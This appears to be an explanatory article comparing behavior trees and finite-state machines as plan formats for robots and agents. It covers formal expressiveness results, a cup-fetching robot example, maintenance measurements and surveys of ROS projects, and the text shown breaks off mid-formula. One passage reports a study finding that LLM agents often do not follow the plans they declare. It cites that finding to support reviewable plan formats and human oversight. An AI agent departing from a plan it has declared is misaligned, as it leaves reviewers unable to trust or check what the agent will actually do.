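# Behavior trees and finite-state machines as bounded plan formats for robots and agents

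## What behavior trees and finite-state machines are

A behavior tree is a plan structured as a tree of tasks and conditions. A robot, game character or software agent re-evaluates the tree from its root at short intervals to select its current action. A finite-state machine, or state machine, is a plan with a fixed set of states, exactly one of which is current at any moment, and rules for moving between them. Engineers use both formats to specify when to switch tasks, such as when a robot should stop driving and start grasping, or break off to charge its battery. The plan calls separate code to carry out each task. Roboticists call such a ready-made capability a skill, and *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione, 2026) gives navigating to a location and grasping an object as typical examples.

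In both formats, the whole control structure can be inspected before the plan runs. If the plan's memory is also finite, a program can in principle list every situation the plan can reach and check each one.

### A state machine that fetches a cup

Biggar, Zamani and Shames (2021), in *An expressiveness hierarchy of Behavior Trees and related architectures*, define a finite-state machine by six items:

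- a finite set of states *Q*
- an initial state *q₀* in *Q*
- a finite set of inputs Σ
- a finite set of actions *A*
- a transition function δ: Σ × *Q* → *Q*, which gives the next state for every pairing of an input with a current state
- an output function ℓ: *Q* → *A*, which assigns one action to each state.

This variant, in which the action depends only on the state, is a Moore machine. Each input is a combination of a few yes-or-no facts that other software extracts from raw sensor readings, such as camera images and voltages.

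One example is a robot that has to fetch a cup from the kitchen and recharge when its battery is low. It needs only five true-or-false facts: battery low (20 percent or less), battery full, at the cup, holding the cup, and cup delivered. These combine into 2⁵ = 32 inputs. Its finite-state machine has five states and starts in "Go to cup".

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Go to cup | Drive to the cup | Recharge, if the battery is low; Grasp cup, if at the cup |
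| Grasp cup | Close the gripper on the cup | Recharge, if the battery is low; Deliver cup, if holding the cup |
| Deliver cup | Carry the cup to the user and hand it over | Done, if the cup is delivered; Recharge, if the battery is low |
| Recharge | Drive to the charger and charge | Once the battery is full: Deliver cup, if holding the cup; otherwise Go to cup |
| Done | Stand still | None |

When two transitions in the last column of the table apply at once, the one listed first takes priority. This can happen if the robot reaches the cup just as its battery runs low. Colledanchise and Ögren (2017) warn in their textbook, *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*, that state machines do not prevent such overlaps by themselves, so the designer has to make the conditions exclusive.

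δ then has 5 × 32 = 160 entries, few enough for a program to check them all, and doing so reveals a fault. Under the rule that Biggar and colleagues use, the machine keeps following transitions on one input until none applies. If a broken gauge reports the battery as both low and full while the robot is on its way to the kitchen, the machine moves from "Go to cup" to "Recharge" and back again without end.

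Larger machines need some grouping. In a hierarchical state machine, a state can contain other states, so the three working states here could sit inside one superstate, and a single low-battery transition out of it would replace the current three. Robohub's *Introduction to behavior trees* (2021) simplifies a very similar battery example this way.

### The same task as a behavior tree

A behavior tree has no current state. The program that runs it, the executor, sends a signal called a tick from the root at a regular rate. A node runs only when a tick reaches it, and it immediately returns one of three statuses to its parent: success if it has achieved its goal, failure if it cannot, running if it is still at work. The cup task looks like this, with the children of each node in the order in which it ticks them:

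```
Fallback (root)
├── Condition: Cup delivered?
└── Sequence: Fetch
    ├── Fallback: Stay charged
    │   ├── Condition: Battery OK?
    │   └── Action: Recharge
    ├── Fallback: Have cup
    │   ├── Condition: Holding cup?
    │   └── Sequence: Pick up
    │       ├── Fallback: Reach cup
    │       │   ├── Condition: At cup?
    │       │   └── Action: Go to cup
    │       └── Action: Grasp cup
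    └── Action: Deliver cup
```

The eight nodes without children are the leaves. A condition leaf checks whether something is true and never returns running. An action leaf does something, usually by calling a skill. *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Iovino, Scukins and colleagues, 2020) notes that a condition is technically a special kind of action, and that designers draw it differently to show that it doesn't change the world.

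The six inner nodes are control-flow nodes, which determine which children get a tick. A sequence is for steps that depend on one another, so it stops at the first child that has not succeeded. A fallback, which many libraries call a selector, tries alternative ways to reach the same goal, so it stops at the first child that has not failed. The pairs in the cup tree, such as "At cup?" followed by "Go to cup", are a common use of the fallback. With this pair, the robot drives to the cup only if it is not already there.

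The cup tree doesn't use two other node types, the parallel node and the decorator. The table gives the rules for all the node types as Colledanchise and Ögren state them.

| Node | Success | Failure | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | All children succeed | A child fails | A child is running |
| Fallback | A child succeeds | All children fail | A child is running |
| Parallel (*N* children, threshold *M*) | At least *M* children succeed | More than *N* − *M* children fail | Otherwise |
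| Decorator (one child) | The designer's own rule | The designer's own rule | The designer's own rule |
| Action | On completion | If completion is impossible | Until then |
| Condition | If true | If false | Never |

A parallel node ticks all its children in the same pass. For example, the robot could carry the cup while watching for people in its path. As Robohub points out, the executor still ticks the children one after another, so this is not parallel computing. A decorator changes the status of its single child or limits when the child gets a tick. A decorator above "Grasp cup" that allows three attempts would let the grasp fail three times, then return failure on every later tick without trying again.

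Nodes often have to share data, so most libraries provide a blackboard, a common store that any node can read and write. If the cup could be in several rooms, one leaf can take the next room from a queue and write it to the blackboard, and "Go to cup" can read its destination from there. The cup tree needs only one entry, a yes-or-no value named *charging*. "Recharge" sets it to yes when it starts and to no when the battery reaches 100 percent. "Battery OK?" succeeds if the charge is above 20 percent and *charging* is no.

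### Two ticks, node by node

At the first tick, the robot is driving to the kitchen and the gauge reads 21 percent. The root ticks "Cup delivered?", which returns failure, and then ticks "Fetch". "Fetch" ticks "Stay charged", which ticks "Battery OK?". The charge is above 20 percent and *charging* is no, so "Battery OK?" returns success, and "Stay charged" returns success without ticking "Recharge". "Fetch" then ticks "Have cup", which ticks "Holding cup?" and gets failure. "Have cup" therefore ticks "Pick up", which ticks "Reach cup", which ticks "At cup?". That also returns failure, so "Reach cup" ticks "Go to cup". The robot is still driving, so "Go to cup" returns running, as does every node above it. "Grasp cup" and "Deliver cup" get no tick.

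Before the next tick the gauge drops to 20 percent. The root again gets failure from "Cup delivered?" and ticks "Fetch", which ticks "Stay charged". "Battery OK?" now returns failure, so "Stay charged" ticks its other child, "Recharge", which sets *charging* to yes, sends the robot towards the charger and returns running. "Stay charged", "Fetch" and the root return running too. The tick doesn't reach "Go to cup", so the executor halts that action. The robot switches from driving to charging because of the order of the branches, although nobody has drawn a link between the two actions.

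Without the blackboard entry, the robot would charge to 21 percent, pass the battery check, set off, drop to 20 percent and turn back, over and over. Colledanchise and Ögren call this chattering. They prevent it in a similar tree by changing the condition so that charging, once started, continues to 100 percent. The state machine needs no blackboard entry because its "Recharge" state already records that the robot is charging. This difference in built-in memory also affects what each format can express.

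In return, the tree handles some events that the state machine's designer forgot. If the cup slips from the gripper during delivery, "Holding cup?" fails at the next tick and the robot goes back for it. Colledanchise and Ögren describe the same effect with a robot that is carrying a ball to a bin when a person takes the ball and throws it on the floor. The state machine in the table has no transition for a dropped cup, so its robot would continue to the user with an empty gripper.

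The behavior described above assumes a sequence that starts again from its first child at every tick, but not every library works that way. The ROS documentation for BehaviorTree.CPP, a widely used C++ library, describes a plain sequence that does not tick earlier children again once a later one is running. If "Fetch" were that kind of sequence, the second tick would go straight to "Have cup" and the robot would keep driving on a low battery. Robohub's example uses a plain sequence for its battery check and notes that the check happens only at the start. A "reactive" sequence starts again from the first child at every tick. Anyone who reviews a tree therefore has to know which library will run it. Some libraries also offer memory nodes, which are designed to skip finished children.

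### From games to robots

Both games and robotics used state machines before behavior trees. According to Colledanchise and Ögren, most teams in the DARPA Grand Challenge, the American military research agency's competition for driverless vehicles, wrote state machines. Game programmers used them for non-player characters, and found them hard to extend as they gave those characters more behaviors.

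Behavior trees grew out of that difficulty in the 2000s. Iovino and colleagues explain that it is unclear exactly who invented them, because programmers shared the ideas in blog posts and conference talks. An early version by Michael Mateas and Andrew Stern had sequences whose steps could succeed or fail, but it had no running status. Without that status, a character has to finish its current task before starting another, whatever happens in the meantime.

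The best-known early case is the shooter game Halo 2. *Handling Complexity in the Halo 2 AI*, by the game's AI programmer, Isla (2005), still uses "hierarchical finite state machine" and "behavior tree" as names for the same structure, which held about 50 behaviors. Most of its branching points worked like fallback nodes. They went through their options in order of priority and ran the first one that was possible, and a higher-priority option could interrupt it on any later tick. *The Behavior Tree Starter Kit*, a later chapter by Champandard and Dunstan in a handbook of game AI, treats behavior trees as an established technique.

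Unreal Engine, a widely used game engine, includes an editor for behavior trees. Epic Games' *Behavior Tree in Unreal Engine Overview* describes two departures from the standard model. Conditions are decorators attached to a branch instead of leaves, and the engine waits for events, such as a change on the blackboard, so it doesn't have to go through the whole tree every frame.

(Systems engineering has an unrelated notation, also called behavior trees, for recording what a system is required to do.)

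Roboticists took up the format later, and two groups did so independently. Iovino and colleagues counted 166 papers on behavior trees in games and robotics by April 2020. Colledanchise and Ögren list several users, including the truck maker Scania, for a self-driving heavy truck, and a Swedish university team in the 2015 Amazon Picking Challenge, where robots had to take products off a shelf.

Much of the growth since then has come through ROS, the Robot Operating System, an open-source framework for robot software. In *The Marathon 2*, Macenski, Martín and colleagues (2020) rebuilt its navigation system for the second version, ROS 2, around a behavior tree. Each action leaf calls a separate server for a task such as planning a route or steering along it. If planning fails, a fallback clears old obstacles from the map. If that does not help, the robot clears all its maps, then turns on the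 spot, then waits for the obstruction to move. Two robots using this system covered a total of 37.4 miles among students on a university campus. The system, now known as Nav2, runs on BehaviorTree.CPP, which *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* (2026) calls the de facto standard for behavior trees in robotics. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses behavior trees on robots that walk and handle objects.

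Filippone and colleagues still describe state machines as the de facto standard for modelling robot behavior in general. ROS users have several current libraries for them, including FlexBE, YASMIN and SMACC2.

### Plans that someone can review before they run

In Nav2, the tree is an XML file that the navigator loads when it starts a task. A developer can change the robot's navigation logic by writing a new file, without changing the program that runs it. A person or another program can therefore read the plan, compare it with an earlier version, or reject it before the robot moves. The Nav2 documentation page *Behavior Trees* adds that keeping the logic in one place allows formal analysis, but it gives popularity and user demand as the main reasons for choosing trees over hierarchical state machines.

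That separation appeals to people who want to review the plans of AI systems, especially agents built on large language models. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends a pattern called plan-then-execute, in which one component writes the complete plan and an executor carries it out only after a person or a program has inspected it. The executor can be ordinary deterministic code with no language model.

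Reviewing an agent's plan is of little use if the agent then does something else. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) tested agents that declared a plan and then worked with it only as text in their context. On household, web and programming tasks, these agents typically preserved the structure of hierarchical plans less than 25 percent of the time. The rate was 66 to 69 percent on a set of web tasks whose plans averaged fewer than four steps. Executors built for a specific kind of plan kept to its structure because the structure was part of their control flow. Executors for behavior trees and state machines work the same way.

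Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford, makes the wider case with his "open agency" model, which he offers as an alternative to a single AI agent that plans in private and acts on its own plans. In an open agency, some models propose plans, other models and people evaluate them, and separate systems carry out the chosen plan in limited steps. Drexler does not prescribe a plan format, and he acknowledges that people will be able to interpret the plans only "with caveats".

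*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, concludes that the way an agent represents its plan largely determines whether formal verification is practical, and finds plans that mix natural language with software calls especially hard to analyse. For a behavior tree or state machine with finite memory, a reviewer can state exactly what the plan must do and have a program check it. A safety property states that something bad never happens, such as the robot running out of charge away from its charger. A liveness property states that something good eventually happens, such as the cup reaching the user. Model checking automatically explores all the states a model can reach to prove such a property or find a counterexample, which is a run that violates it.

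Without its *charging* entry, the cup tree could pass a check of the safety property but fail a check of the other property. The robot never runs out of charge as long as 20 percent is enough to get back to the charger. But if the battery runs low on the way to the cup, and the cup is farther away than the robot can travel on one percent of charge, the robot goes back and forth near its charger forever. A model checker would return that run as the counterexample.

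## Choosing between a behavior tree and a state machine

The cup robot can run on either format, but each needed an addition that the other didn't. The tree needed a blackboard entry to remember that the robot was charging, and the state machine needed another transition so that the robot could go back for a dropped cup. Larger plans run into the same problems, so the choice depends mostly on how much the robot has to remember and how often somebody will have to change the plan.

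### A plan as a map from inputs to actions

To compare what the formats can express, Biggar and colleagues ignore how a plan looks and consider only which actions it selects. At every decision the plan receives an input from the set Σ and selects an action from the set *A*. Earlier inputs may influence the selection, so a plan amounts to a map

*f*: Σ\* → *A*

where Σ\* is the set of all finite sequences of inputs. After the inputs *x₀*, *x₁* and *x₂*, for example, the robot carries out *f*(*x₀*, *x₁*, *x₂*). Two plans with the same map are interchangeable. One format is more expressive than another if it can produce all of the other's maps and at least one more.

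A plan is reactive if only the latest input matters. In that case there is a simpler map *r*: Σ → *A* such that

*f*(*x₀*, …, *xₙ*) = *r*(*xₙ*)

A behavior tree without memory nodes or a blackboard is reactive, because every tick starts at the root and nothing carries over from the previous tick.

The state machine for the cup task is not reactive. Suppose the robot is at its charger with an empty gripper and a battery at 50 percent. None of its five facts is true: the battery is neither low nor full, the robot is not at the cup or holding it, and nobody has received a cup. If the current state is "Recharge", the robot keeps charging. If it is "Go to cup", the initial state, the robot leaves for the kitchen. A memoryless tree that uses only these five facts has to do the same thing in both cases.

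Biggar and colleagues compare behavior trees and state machines with two older formats. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions with an action at the end of each path. A teleo-reactive program is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the robot always follows the first rule whose condition is true. Their proofs put the formats in three levels, each strictly more expressive than the one above it in the table.

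| Formats | What they can express |
|---|---|
| Memoryless behavior trees, decision trees, teleo-reactive programs | Every reactive plan and nothing else |
| Behavior trees with memory nodes | Some plans that depend on the past |
| State machines, and all of the formats in the first row once they can read and write a variable with finitely many values | Every plan that needs only finite memory |

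The equality in the first row has a short proof. A reactive plan is a lookup table with one action for each input, which for the cup robot means 32 rows. A teleo-reactive program can copy the table with one rule per row. A decision tree can test the same conditions in the same order, and Colledanchise and Ögren had already shown how to turn a decision tree into a behavior tree. The proofs leave out the parallel node to avoid questions of concurrency.

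### What a tree without memory cannot do

The simplest plan beyond the first row is "do A until it succeeds, then do B forever". For example, a robot might have to drive to the front door and from then on follow the visitor. A sequence of "Drive to door" and "Follow visitor" fails here because it starts from "Drive to door" at every tick. When the robot reaches the door, "Drive to door" returns success and the sequence ticks "Follow visitor". But when the visitor walks into the living room and the robot follows, the robot is no longer at the door. At the next tick, "Drive to door" returns running again, and the robot turns back.

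Rearranging the nodes doesn't help, because a reactive plan always produces the same action for the same input. The input in the living room is the same as it was at the start, when the right action was to drive to the door.

Memory nodes solve this problem. A sequence with memory doesn't tick a child again once that child has succeeded, so the robot would stay with the visitor. However, its memory is cleared when the whole sequence succeeds or fails. If "Follow visitor" failed for a moment because someone stepped in between, the robot would go back to the door. Biggar and colleagues therefore also consider a decorator they call eternal memory, which ticks its child until the child succeeds and returns success from then on. With this decorator above "Drive to door", the robot never returns to the door.

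### Why memory nodes still fall short

Even with both kinds of memory, a tree cannot reproduce every state machine. The proof uses a machine with three states, which could belong to a robot that packs boxes:

- "Fetch box" leads to "Pick item" when it succeeds.
- "Pick item" leads to "Pack item" when it succeeds. If it fails, because no item is within reach, the robot stays in this state and tries again.
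- "Pack item" leads back to "Pick item" when it succeeds, and to "Fetch box" when it fails because the box is full.

The table shows six inputs in a row. Each input consists of the status that each action would return at that moment.

| Step | Fetch box | Pick item | Pack item | The machine selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | running | running | running | Fetch box |
| 2 | success | running | running | Pick item |
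| 3 | running | success | running | Pack item |
| 4 | running | failure | success | Pick item |
| 5 | running | success | running | Pack item |
| 6 | running | running | failure | Fetch box |

Suppose a tree with memory nodes has matched the state machine up to step 4, where it selects "Pick item", which returns failure. A tree returns the status of the last leaf it ticks, so the root also fails and all the memory nodes reset. At step 5 the tree starts over, so it must select "Fetch box", as it did at step 1. "Fetch box" again returns running, and the robot leaves to get a new box although the old one still has room.

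Eternal memory doesn't solve the tree's problem, because each of these decorators can change what it returns only once. If the robot repeats the six steps enough times, all the decorators will have stopped changing, and the tree will then behave as if it didn't have them.

The result applies to trees that use only the machine's own actions and conditions. A designer who ran into this problem would probably add a blackboard entry. Biggar and colleagues say it is unclear which real tasks need exactly the middle level of expressiveness.

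### Simulating a state machine in a tree

One variable is enough to reach the last row of the hierarchy. The construction numbers the states of the machine from 1 to *n*, stores the number of the current state in a variable *v*, and gives each state its own branch. For the cup robot, with *v* starting at 1, the tree looks like this:

```
Fallback (root)
├── Sequence: Go to cup
│   ├── Condition: v = 1?
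│   └── Fallback
│       ├── Sequence
│       │   ├── Condition: Battery low?
│       │   └── Action: Write 4 to v and recharge
│       ├── Sequence
│       │   ├── Condition: At cup?
│       │   └── Action: Write 2 to v and grasp cup
│       └── Action: Go to cup
├── Sequence: Grasp cup
│   ├── Condition: v = 2?
│   └── ...
├── Sequence: Deliver cup
│   ├── Condition: v = 3?
│   └── ...
├── Sequence: Recharge
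│   ├── Condition: v = 4?
│   └── ...
└── Sequence: Done
    ├── Condition: v = 5?
    └── ...
```

At each tick exactly one of the conditions on *v* succeeds, so the tick enters the branch for the current state. That branch tests the state's transitions in order of priority. If one applies, the action leaf writes the number of the new state and starts that state's action. If none applies, the robot continues with the current action. The action leaves in this tree always return running, so the tick ends at the first one it reaches and *v* cannot change twice in one tick. (The machine of Biggar and colleagues can pass through several states on one input. To match it exactly, the leaf writes the state in which the machine comes to rest.)

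A state machine can also simulate a tree that has a variable, provided the variable has a finite range. If the machine makes one transition per tick, it needs at most one state for each combination of an action and a stored value. The cup tree has five actions, counting standing still, and its *charging* entry has two values, so ten states are enough. With unbounded variables, a tree can compute things that no finite-state machine can, and can even be Turing complete.

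### Memory at the price of readability

The simulation shows that a behavior tree can express what a state machine can, but the resulting tree would be hard to maintain. In an ordinary tree, the order of the branches shows their priority, and each branch makes sense by itself. Here the order of the five main branches makes no difference. To learn what the robot does after grasping the cup, which the state machine shows with an arrow, a reader has to look up which number the leaf writes and then find the branch that tests for it.

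Biggar and colleagues call a plan readable if its visual structure corresponds closely to the behavior it produces. They take the idea from a dispute about programming languages. In 1968, Edsger Dijkstra argued against the "go to" statement, which lets a program jump from one line to any other, because it makes a program hard to follow from its text. He preferred nested blocks, a style that became known as structured programming. Corrado Böhm and Giuseppe Jacopini had proved in 1966 that any program can be rewritten without jumps if it may use extra variables.

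A later proof of their theorem works like the tree above. One variable records the place that the original program has reached, and a single loop repeatedly looks up that place and runs the matching piece of code. The computer scientist Donald Knuth objected that such a translation removes the jumps but "we've actually lost all the structure". Knuth and Robert Floyd also proved that some programs need extra variables to avoid jumps. Biggar and colleagues see their hierarchy as the counterpart of that proof for behavior trees. Most programming languages compromised by using mainly blocks, with a few restricted jumps such as "break" and "return". Biggar and colleagues expect that robot plans will likewise not always be able to avoid state machines.

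They conclude that memory makes a tree more expressive and less readable. They support this with argument and examples, but did not test how well people read the different versions. The examples show that memory can enter a tree without any visible variable. A condition such as "Have opened door?" depends on the past, but the tree does not show when it became true. For many tasks, it can be replaced with "Door open?", which checks only the present state.

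A similar repair works for the cup tree. If the robot can sense that it is at its charger, "Battery OK?" can fail when the charge is at or below 20 percent, or when the robot is at the charger and the battery is not yet full. The tree then no longer needs its *charging* entry and is reactive again. A small side effect is that a robot that starts its task at the charger with a half-full battery will fully charge first. For a designer who prefers trees, it is worth looking for such a sensor reading before adding memory.

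### Counting transitions

A state machine with *n* states can have up to *n*(*n* − 1) transitions from one state to another. It needs all of them if events can force the robot from any state into any other. That makes 20 transitions for the five states of the cup robot and 552 for 24 states. In a behavior tree, a new branch has one link to its parent, however large the rest of the tree is.

Real state machines rarely need every possible transition, so the work they take in practice depends on the task. *Comparison between Behavior Trees and Finite State Machines* (Iovino, Förster and colleagues, 2025) measured this work for a mobile robot with an arm that fetches cubes and takes them to a delivery station. Both formats called the same code for driving, grasping and placing, so the plans differed only in how they switched between these skills.

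The first state machine went through the steps in a fixed order. It worked only if every step succeeded, and after a failure the robot had to start again. To make the comparison fair, a "selector" state was added. Any state that fails hands over to the selector, which checks the situation and chooses where to resume. Adding it took 15 edits for a machine with four working states. The behavior tree didn't need a selector because it already checks the situation at every tick.

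They then extended both plans step by step. Their main measure was graph edit distance, the smallest number of additions, removals and substitutions of nodes and links that turns the old plan into the new one.

| Plan | Tree: nodes, links | Machine: states, transitions | Edits to the tree | Edits to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch one cube | 14, 13 | 6, 18 | – | – |
| The same, with recharging | 18, 17 | 7, 25 | 8 | 8 |
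| The same, with recharging and docking | 21, 20 | 8, 30 | 6 | 6 or 8 |
| Search for and fetch five cubes, then dock | 77, 76 | 24, 90 | – | – |
| The same, with recharging | 80, 79 | 25, 115 | 6 | 26 |

(The paper gives two figures for adding docking to the machine. The change in size, one state and five transitions, agrees with the lower one.)

Small plans take about the same effort to change in either format. When Iovino and colleagues made four changes to the one-cube plan, the state machine needed fewer edits than the tree for two of them. Making the robot tuck in its arm after grasping took five edits instead of six, and adding docking took five instead of eight. In the large plan, the robot must be able to break off and recharge from every state, so the state machine needs a new transition from each one, while the tree needs only the same small branch as before.

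With recharging, though, the five-cube tree is larger than the machine, with 159 nodes and links compared with 140 states and transitions. Iovino and colleagues also give rough formulas for plans with *M* skills. A tree has about 7*M* − 1 elements, and a machine has about 5*M* + 4, plus *M* − 1 for each state the robot must be able to enter from anywhere. By these formulas, a machine with more than four skills is smaller than the tree if it has one such state, but larger if it has two, such as recharging and an emergency shutdown.

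With a second interruption, the designer must also decide which one takes priority. In the tree, the order of the branches sets the priority, and the designer can change it by swapping two branches. In the machine, each state's code tests for the interruptions, so changing the priority means editing every state. Repeating the same test in each state also makes it easy to introduce mistakes. In the paper's sketch of a driving state, the test is reversed and, as printed, sends the robot to recharge when its battery is *not* low.

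### How far the measurements go

The robot behaved much the same and worked about equally well under both formats, in simulation and in a laboratory run with a real two-armed robot. In the laboratory run, the robot responded to a simulated low battery while carrying a cube. It went to recharge, resumed the delivery and docked. This study's case for behavior trees is therefore entirely about maintenance.

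Another of its measures, cyclomatic complexity, makes the gap look far bigger than it is. It is meant to measure how tangled a control structure is, and it rises from 14 for the first machine to 92 for the last. Because of the way the measure applies to trees, every tree scores 1 whatever its size, so the score cannot show that one tree is harder to change than another.

The edit counts are more informative, but they depend on the design of the state machine. The machine that needed 26 edits was flat. With a superstate, as in the hierarchical cup machine, one low-battery transition would have been enough. Iovino and colleagues tested a hierarchical machine only in a form that imitates a tree node by node, and it was large and hard to read. They argue that designers must build hierarchies by hand and that the same difficulty returns inside each superstate. That is plausible for a plan whose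 structure keeps changing, but a superstate would have removed most of the difference in edits for one battery check.

The tree's advantage also depends on its branches being independent, which they are only if they don't communicate through the blackboard. If one branch reads an entry that another writes, moving or deleting either can break the other, and the edit count doesn't reflect this dependency.

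Edit counts also don't measure how well people work with either format. The study did not time any programmers, and the researchers left out a user study because its results would depend heavily on the users' experience and the task. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) lists a 2025 experiment that compared how well people understand and write robot missions in the two formats. *Coordinating Task Switching in a Robotics Multi-Agent System Using Behavior Trees* (2026) describes a team of robots whose developers replaced a state machine with a tree. The developers found the tree easier to extend, because adding a role to the team takes one additional node, which handles the swap with a compatible role. They write that the tree's diagram may look more complex than the old one but shows more of what the system does. These are the developers' opinions of their own redesign, and no measurements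 support them.

### What robot developers build

Iovino and colleagues found this difference in a machine with 24 states, so its practical importance depends on how large real plans are. For *Behavior Trees and State Machines in Robotics Applications* (2022), Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues searched GitHub for robot projects that use ROS. After removing copies, courses and tutorials, they had 658 behavior trees from 169 projects and 2,507 state machines from 620 projects. They analysed 75 of each in detail.

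The state machines had nine states on average, and the trees had 26 nodes. That difference overstates how much more the trees do, because the node count includes control-flow nodes, which made up about a third of the total. Most plans were shallow. The trees were five levels deep on average, and only 14 of the 75 state machines had nested states. An earlier study of the trees alone, *Behavior Trees in Action* (Ghzouli, Berger and colleagues, 2020), reported that 33 percent had fewer than ten nodes and only 11 percent had more than 50.

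At these sizes, most projects would gain little from the ease of changing a large tree. But Ghzouli and colleagues suggest that developers keep state machines small because large ones become hard to understand, which may partly explain the sizes. A task that needs 40 states may therefore end up as a tree, several separate machines or ordinary code, and would not appear in the sample as a large state machine.

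The mix of control-flow nodes also suggests that many trees are simple. Of these nodes, 56 percent were sequences, 21 percent fallbacks, 16 percent decorators and 7 percent parallel nodes. A tree that mostly runs steps in a fixed order has little need for the format's ability to change course. But this evidence is inconclusive, because a sequence may also contain a check, such as the battery check in the cup tree, that interrupts everything after it.

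Supporters of behavior trees often argue that branches are easy to reuse. Ghzouli and colleagues looked for reuse of single skills and of whole tasks, which are subtrees in a behavior tree and nested machines in a state machine. The table gives the share of plans with each kind of reuse.

| Kind of reuse | Trees | State machines |
|---|---|---|
| Skill used several times within one plan | 30% | 1% |
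| Skill imported from another file | 56% | 67% |
| Skill copied and altered | 16% | 20% |
| Task used several times within one plan | 18% | Almost none |
| Task imported from another file | 3% | 8% |
| Task copied and altered | 48% | 29% |

Behavior trees reuse parts within a plan more than state machines do. In one retirement-home robot, for example, several branches share a single "Recharge" subtree. But when developers needed a whole task again, they mostly copied it and changed the copy, even more often in trees than in state machines. Ghzouli and colleagues explain that similar missions often share skills but combine them differently. An error in one subtree may also be present in its altered copies, so a reviewer needs to check each copy separately.

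Plans written with BehaviorTree.CPP also showed more reuse than those written with PyTrees. BehaviorTree.CPP stores the tree in an XML file and comes with a graphical editor, whereas in PyTrees, a Python library, the tree is part of the program. Drawing the tree of a PyTrees robot project requires a working ROS installation and sometimes a simulation of the robot. Most state-machine tools have the same drawback because they define states and transitions directly in code, as *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning* points out. Even an XML file contains only part of the plan's meaning, because the tree's leaves are ordinary code. In most of the trees that Ghzouli and colleagues examined, the plan and that code were practically impossible to separate.

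Trees were catching up quickly when the survey ended. Its unfiltered first search found 1,086 projects with state machines and 271 with trees. But from 2018 to 2021, the number of active projects with BehaviorTree.CPP or PyTrees grew almost tenfold, while the number with SMACH, the most common state-machine library, grew by a factor of about 1.6. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes trees as one of the most used behavior models in robotics.

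### The case for state machines

A state machine is easier to follow than a behavior tree while it runs. If the robot is in "Grasp cup", the outgoing transitions show everything it could do next. In a tree, any tick can interrupt the current action and start another in a distant branch, so an observer has to keep the whole tree in mind. Iovino and colleagues, who generally favour trees, agree and expect operators to need more training to supervise a tree. Software can help by coloring nodes according to current status.

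State machines are also easier to learn. Factory engineers already use a closely related notation, sequential function charts, to program industrial controllers. Newcomers to behavior trees have to learn about ticks, statuses and control-flow nodes before they can understand a plan. Ghzouli and colleagues add that developers have to write their own node types, which is close to extending a programming language, and that many robotics engineers have no formal training in software engineering.

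If the steps always come in the same order and nothing is likely to interrupt them, a tree has no advantage, because a sequence with memory behaves the same as a simple chain of states. When a task goes back to earlier steps, as the packing robot's does, a state machine can show each return as a transition. A tree has no jumps, so it has to use memory and conditions instead.

In some respects, the tools for state machines are at least as good as those for behavior trees. FlexBE has a graphical editor, generates much of the repetitive code and checks a plan for consistency before running it. Its states can have an autonomy threshold, which lets a person help decide whether to move on. SMACH is more limited. Its current state blocks everything else until it returns a result, so designers have to build any response to events into the states.

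### Matching the format to the task

| Feature of the task | Format that suits it |
|---|---|
| A short, fixed series of steps in a controlled place | State machine |
| The same situation calls for different actions, depending on what happened before | State machine, or a tree with memory nodes in simple cases |
| Repeated returns to earlier steps | State machine |
| An operator has to predict or approve the next step | State machine |
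| Several interruptions that can come at any time, in a clear order of priority | Behavior tree |
| People or accidents may undo finished steps, or complete steps in advance | Behavior tree |
| Somebody will keep adding and reordering behaviors | Behavior tree |
| A few distinct modes, with many possible interruptions within each | State machine with a tree in each state |

The choice also depends on who will write the plan and, if a language model will write it, on which format the model gets right more often.

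Biggar and colleagues recommend the mixture in the last row for trees that would otherwise test a stored "mode", because a separate state machine shows how the mode changes. Iovino and colleagues describe such a design for a robot that charges explosives in underground mines. Operators switch between the modes of a state machine, and a behavior tree controls the robot within each mode. Some designs instead put small state machines inside the nodes of a tree, for steps that need their own memory.

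The first arrangement would suit the cup robot well. Its state machine needs only two states, "Work" and "Recharge", with a transition to "Recharge" when the battery is low and one back to "Work" when it is full. Inside "Work", a memoryless tree fetches and delivers the cup. This version needs neither the blackboard entry nor an extra transition for a dropped cup.

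## Keeping the number of reachable states finite

A reachable state is a combination of plan, memory and environment values that some run of the plan can produce. The cup tree's blackboard has a single yes-or-no entry, which adds little for a model checker to explore. Other trees store whole numbers, text or lists, and a program that tries to list all their reachable states may never finish. A tree's shape does not show how many reachable states it has, since one five-node tree can have fewer than a million while another with the same shape has an unlimited number.

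### A five-node tree without an upper limit

A Collatz sequence starts with any positive whole number. If the number is even, the next one is half of it. If it is odd, the next one is three times the number plus 1. Serbinowska, Robinette and colleagues (2024), in *Formalizing Stateful Behavior Trees*, compute the sequence with this tree, which keeps the current number in a blackboard entry *x*:

```
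Fallback (root)
├── Sequence: Halve
│   ├── Condition: x even?
│   └── Action: Set x to x / 2
└── Action: Set x to 3x + 1
```

Both actions return success immediately, so each tick computes one new number. Suppose *x* starts at 6. At the first tick, "x even?" succeeds and the first action sets *x* to 3. At the second tick, "x even?" fails, so "Halve" fails too, and the root ticks its other child, which sets *x* to 10. The next numbers are 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, after which the tree repeats 4, 2, 1 forever. In this run *x* takes only nine different values.

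If *x* starts at 27 instead, it climbs as high as 9,232 before it comes down to 1. According to the Collatz conjecture, every starting number eventually leads to 1. Even if this is true, no single limit on *x* would cover all the runs, because the starting number can be arbitrarily large.

### Translating a finite tree into a state machine

As Biggar and colleagues proved, a tree whose extra variables have finitely many values can express no more than a state machine. Serbinowska and colleagues give a translation that follows the tree node by node within each tick. Each state of the resulting machine records three things:

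- which node is active
- the status of every node, which is success, failure, running or "invalid" (the node has not returned anything yet in this tick)
- the value of every blackboard entry.

A tree with *k* nodes and *b* possible combinations of blackboard values therefore has at most

*n* = *k* × 4*ᵏ* × *b*

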